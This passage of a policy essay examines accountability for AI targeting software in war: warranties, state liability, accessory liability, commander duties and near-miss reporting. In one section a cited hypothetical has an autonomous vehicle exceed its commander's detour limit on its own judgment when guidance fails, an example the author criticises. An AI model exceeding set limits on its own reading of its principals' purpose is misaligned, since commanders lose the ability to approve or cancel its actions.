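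Breaking the promise must also cost the vendor more than keeping it. Suppose building the display properly would cost the vendor $3 million, and the contract lets the military recover $5 million if the display fails. If the military has only a 50 per cent chance of noticing the failure, the vendor expects to lose $2.5 million by skipping the work, which is less than the work would cost. If testing raises the chance to 90 per cent, the expected loss is $4.5 million and the vendor should build the display properly. A warranty is therefore weak unless the military has testers to find failures. It must also cover each new version of the model, because an update within 30 days could otherwise leave the military with a promise about software it no longer uses.

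Vendors would charge more for such terms, and some would refuse to predict how a model will behave in an unfamiliar war. They have good reason not to guarantee accuracy against an enemy who adapts, but much less reason not to guarantee the date of a record, which their own software handles. No such warranty for targeting software is well known publicly, so we can only guess whether vendors would accept one.

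techUK (2026), a British technology trade body, carries an argument that liability alone cannot close the accountability gap in fields such as defence. It favours remedies that go beyond paying damages, such as correcting a system, stopping it or monitoring it. A contract can include all three. For a military in the middle of a war, the right to a corrected screen within a week may be worth more than a refund.

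### Making the state pay

A state is already responsible for what its armed forces do. If they break the law of war, the state must end the violation, offer guarantees that it won't happen again and make reparations, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) relies on this rule for the rare case in which software fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. Any state that wants the benefits of AI weapons has to accept the consequences when they behave unpredictably.

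The law professor Rebecca Crootof would build on this with "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. In a 2016 article, Crootof proposed holding states liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone intended them. In a 2022 article, Crootof proposed that states should pay for civilian harm in war even when the attack was lawful.

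If the unit took every feasible precaution and still mistook the garage for a rocket store, the strike may have been lawful, in which case nobody would owe the mechanics' families anything under present law. The second proposal, war torts, would require the state to compensate them without anyone having to prove what the lieutenant was thinking.

Whether this would change the software depends on how much is paid for each death. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the US military made voluntary condolence payments that news agencies put at about $6,000 for each person killed. At that rate, the deaths of nine mechanics would cost $54,000, far less than a $5 million display to prevent them. At $1 million a death, they would cost $9 million, and the display would pay for itself if it prevented one such strike. The money would also have to come out of the budget of the programme office that buys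 the software, because the office may hardly notice if the treasury pays.

War torts would reward any method of reducing civilian deaths. That could be a clearer screen, but also a more accurate opaque model, more analysts or a ban on strikes in industrial districts. This is sensible if the aim is to save lives. But since the families would not have to show why the strike happened, the state could pay them without ever finding out. They would then have money and an admission of state responsibility, but no explanation of why anyone thought the garage held rockets.

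It is also unclear who would make states pay. Crootof's scheme depends on governments accepting claims from people they have bombed, and the government with the most targeting software has not publicly accepted responsibility for Minab.

### Software as a subordinate or an accomplice

Scharf and Bazzy's two-part proposal relies mainly on criminal law. First, judges would treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander's duty to train subordinates would then mean testing the software and correcting its errors, and the duty to prevent violations would mean monitoring it and being able to stop it. Because punishing a program is useless, investigators would look for the people at fault. Second, Scharf and Bazzy would treat developers and procurement officers as a kind of commander, because they set the thresholds and choose the data that determine which targets a field commander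 sees.

The second part treats the software as a "digital co-perpetrator", though nobody would put it on trial, and the people behind it as accessories, who help with a crime without carrying it out. This approach is modeled on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom prosecutors charged as a principal in an attack on the village of Bogoro. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted him as an accessory instead, because he had knowingly made a significant contribution to the attack, including by supplying weapons.

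The comparison fails because the other participants' intentions differ. Katanga's fighters meant to attack villagers, and the rule the court applied covers contributions to a crime committed by a group with a common purpose. In the garage case, the lieutenant made an honest mistake, so, as with command responsibility, there is no underlying crime. A judge who convicted the engineer as an accessory would first have to explain whose crime the engineer had assisted.

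Scharf and Bazzy expect accessory liability to remove the reward for ignorance that ordinary criminal law gives developers and officers. This is the most attractive part of their proposal, but it depends on what the accused must have known, which they do not settle. In some places they would punish people who knowingly rely on risky software, and in others those who "knew or should have known" that their work helped to bypass legal safeguards. A developer who avoids testing the software on workshops would still escape liability under the first standard. Only the second gives the developer a reason to test, but it is harder to reconcile with the usual requirement of a guilty mind for serious crimes.

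They reject the simpler solution of strict liability, under which a prosecutor would not have to prove fault. They argue that it would remove the moral element from some of the most serious crimes and would require a new treaty when states are reluctant to sign one. Both objections are fair. Their own approach avoids the need for a treaty but depends on judges being willing to extend the law. The United States and Israel also do not accept the authority of the International Criminal Court, which convicted Katanga.

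The proposal would at least cover people who can redesign a screen, but it would also cover a junior programmer who wrote one component and had no idea how the army would use it. Prosecutors would need to distinguish that programmer from a manager who read a warning about outdated records and shipped the product anyway.

### What remains for the commander

The commander remains responsible under all of these schemes. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) would define that responsibility differently. They think "meaningful human control" requires too much supervision of each action, which is impractical when an enemy is jamming the radio. They would instead extend mission command to machines. Under this method, which armies already use, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them work out how. The commander would be accountable for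 the machine's purpose and limits, and the machine would act within them.

One illustration is an imaginary uncrewed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, orders the vehicle to favour concealment over speed, and tells it to ask for guidance if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's request for guidance fails to get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves the detour partway through.

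Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success because the vehicle exceeded its limit to serve the commander's wider purpose. It probably was for an evacuation, but a targeting system that exceeded a limit based on a guess about the commander's purpose would be alarming, since nobody can approve or cancel a strike after the bomb has landed.

Explanations remain just as necessary under this model. Hepworth and colleagues want the machine's outputs to be transparent enough for the commander to understand and verify, and in their story the vehicle repeats its orders back before it leaves. Targeting software could similarly report, before nominating any targets, that it would treat heavy vehicles at night as a sign of a depot. An officer who knew the town could then point out that the bus company also runs heavy vehicles at night.

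They also want the military unit to be accountable as a team. This suits failures that many people contributed to. But a unit cannot explain itself to a bereaved family, so someone still has to decide who speaks for it and who bears the consequences.

West gives the commander's duty more definite content. The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 calls for "appropriate care" in the use of military AI, a phrase with no settled legal meaning. West, a former Canadian army officer, turns it into three questions about the commander:

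- Did the commander reasonably understand how the system works?
- Did the commander authorise it for its intended use and in line with the law?
- If it malfunctioned or behaved unpredictably, or if a subordinate used it without authorisation, did the commander then do what the law requires?

A commander who fails any of these tests is liable if a war crime follows. If the commander passes them all, an investigation may still find that a manufacturer, tester, programmer or operator was negligent and can be held accountable. If nobody was at fault, the state remains responsible. West therefore thinks fears of an accountability gap are exaggerated.

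The first question is the one that bears on explainability. West writes that before relying on software to choose targets, a commander should know, among other things, how often someone updates the data and how the system weighs new information against old. A commander who had insisted on knowing this would have learned about the phone records before the unit approved its first target. West adds that the law prohibits commanders from relying on a system unless they are confident they can use it lawfully.

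This gives commanders the power to refuse a tool, but they still can't get answers from a vendor who has none, and a commander who refuses may have to fight with a slower staff and no replacement. Headquarters can easily overrule one refusal. If several commanders refused the same tool for the same reason, the programme office could resolve their objections only by fixing the tool.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Lukas Filler blames any accountability gap on deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and argues that responsibility should follow authority. Filler warns of "moral car washing", in which senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge, control or evidence, so that blame falls on their subordinates. In Filler's view, commanders who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

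Filler's claim fits the garage example well. The military chose to field the software without measuring its errors by district, and set a pace that left the lieutenant two minutes for each target. The claim fits less well if the military tested the software carefully and it then failed in some new way. Fielding the software was still a choice in that case, but a reasonable one, and an inquiry may find nobody to blame. Compensation from the state would then matter most.

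### Punishing errors or hearing about them

A system's designers can only fix errors they know about, and the people who notice an error first are often those who nearly made it. To encourage such people to speak up, NASA has run a confidential reporting programme for the American aviation regulator since 1976, open to pilots, controllers and mechanics. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the regulator may still record the violation.

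People who recommend this protection for AI sometimes forget its limits. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, so it applies to a near miss over an airport but not to a crash. On the same terms, a lieutenant could safely report almost approving the garage, but not actually approving it.

West stresses the opposite approach. Units need procedures to report, investigate and punish uses of AI that break the law, the rules of engagement or their own limits, and the punishment should be routine and transparent. The two approaches can work together, because West is concerned with violations and most near misses with software involve none. They conflict when officers cannot tell in advance whether their case involves a violation. A lieutenant who rejects the garage at the last moment may remember approving four similar buildings last week and decide to say nothing.

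When officers are afraid to report near misses, a fault can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose outdated phone records cause 20 near misses in a month, and engineers need about three reports to recognise the pattern. If frightened officers report only one, the engineers will probably treat it as an oddity. The pattern should be obvious if officers are protected and report eight.

Militaries have experience separating investigations meant to improve safety from those that can lead to discipline. After a serious crash, the US Air Force can hold a safety investigation, in which witnesses may speak under a promise of confidentiality, and a separate legal investigation that can lead to discipline. An army could do the same after a mistaken strike and so avoid a delay in sharing lessons like the one that followed Minab.

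Some organisations within the UK Ministry of Defence have Responsible AI Officers at working level, who report AI incidents and pass problems up to the senior officer. The ministry compares them to the people who run safety and mishap programmes. However, these officers report within their own organisation, whereas pilots send their safety reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the US Senate's draft defence bill would also raise the question of whether contributors have any protection.

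Incident reporting helps explainability in one way that punishment doesn't, by giving engineers examples of what to fix, such as "The score stayed at 91 when I pointed out the buses." But it is more limited in targeting than in flying, because a pilot usually knows about a near miss, while a lieutenant who has bombed the wrong building may never find out. Confidential reports also do nothing for victims' families, who would need an investigation that can name people, or at least a government that admits what happened.

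### Too many people or too few

Critics of shared responsibility call its main weakness the problem of many hands. Scharf and Bazzy quote a description of this problem, in which so many people contribute to an AI system that none of them will have done enough to deserve the blame. In 2018, diplomats at the United Nations discussed a diagram that showed human involvement at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life, but Holland Michel notes that more points of involvement can make the responsible person harder to find. No one was disciplined after the Kabul strike, which lends some support to this objection.

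The opposite danger is the moral crumple zone. If the lieutenant bears all the responsibility, investigators will always have someone to blame, and the software will stay as it was. Punishing the lieutenant might make the next one slower and more careful, but it cannot add a date to the screen, because lieutenants don't have access to the code.

Concentrating blame on the operator is a worse way to make systems explainable than sharing responsibility. Shared responsibility sometimes produces no consequences, but when it works, it reaches someone who can change the design. Blaming the operator can succeed as discipline and still leave the fault in place for the next shift. Concentrating responsibility on a senior official who controls both the budget and the requirements might be better than sharing it.

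Sharing also need not mean dividing one quantity of blame into ever smaller pieces. If a nurse gives the wrong drug and a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle, each can be fully responsible for a separate failure. The garage strike might involve four:

| Failure | Who should answer | What that person could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The score gave too much weight to old phone records | The vendor's product manager | The model or the display |
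| Nobody had tested the software among workshops | The official who accepted the tests | The test plan |
| Operators had two minutes for each target | The commander who set the pace | Staffing or the number of targets |
| The lieutenant ignored the buses outside | The lieutenant | That approval |

Each person here is responsible for something within their power, and none can avoid that responsibility by blaming the others. The lieutenant failed only if the buses were visible or the screen showed a warning. If neither was true, the last row is empty and the inquiry should say so.

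A list like this works only if someone writes it before the strike. Holland Michel suggests that militaries map how a system and its users might fail, and ask who would be responsible for each failure. At Minab, that exercise might have shown that no one was responsible for moving an analyst's note from one database to another. It would also have shown that naming people isn't enough unless a superior will ask them about their decisions afterwards, since CNN's sources say that senior officers had to approve targets with old data and did so for convenience.

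The officials best placed to list who is responsible for each decision are often the ones the list would expose to blame. A programme manager has little reason to record that the test plan left out workshops, and a commander may not want to sign as the person responsible for the pace of a campaign. Legislators or an outside inspector would probably have to require the list and keep a system out of service until every entry had a name.
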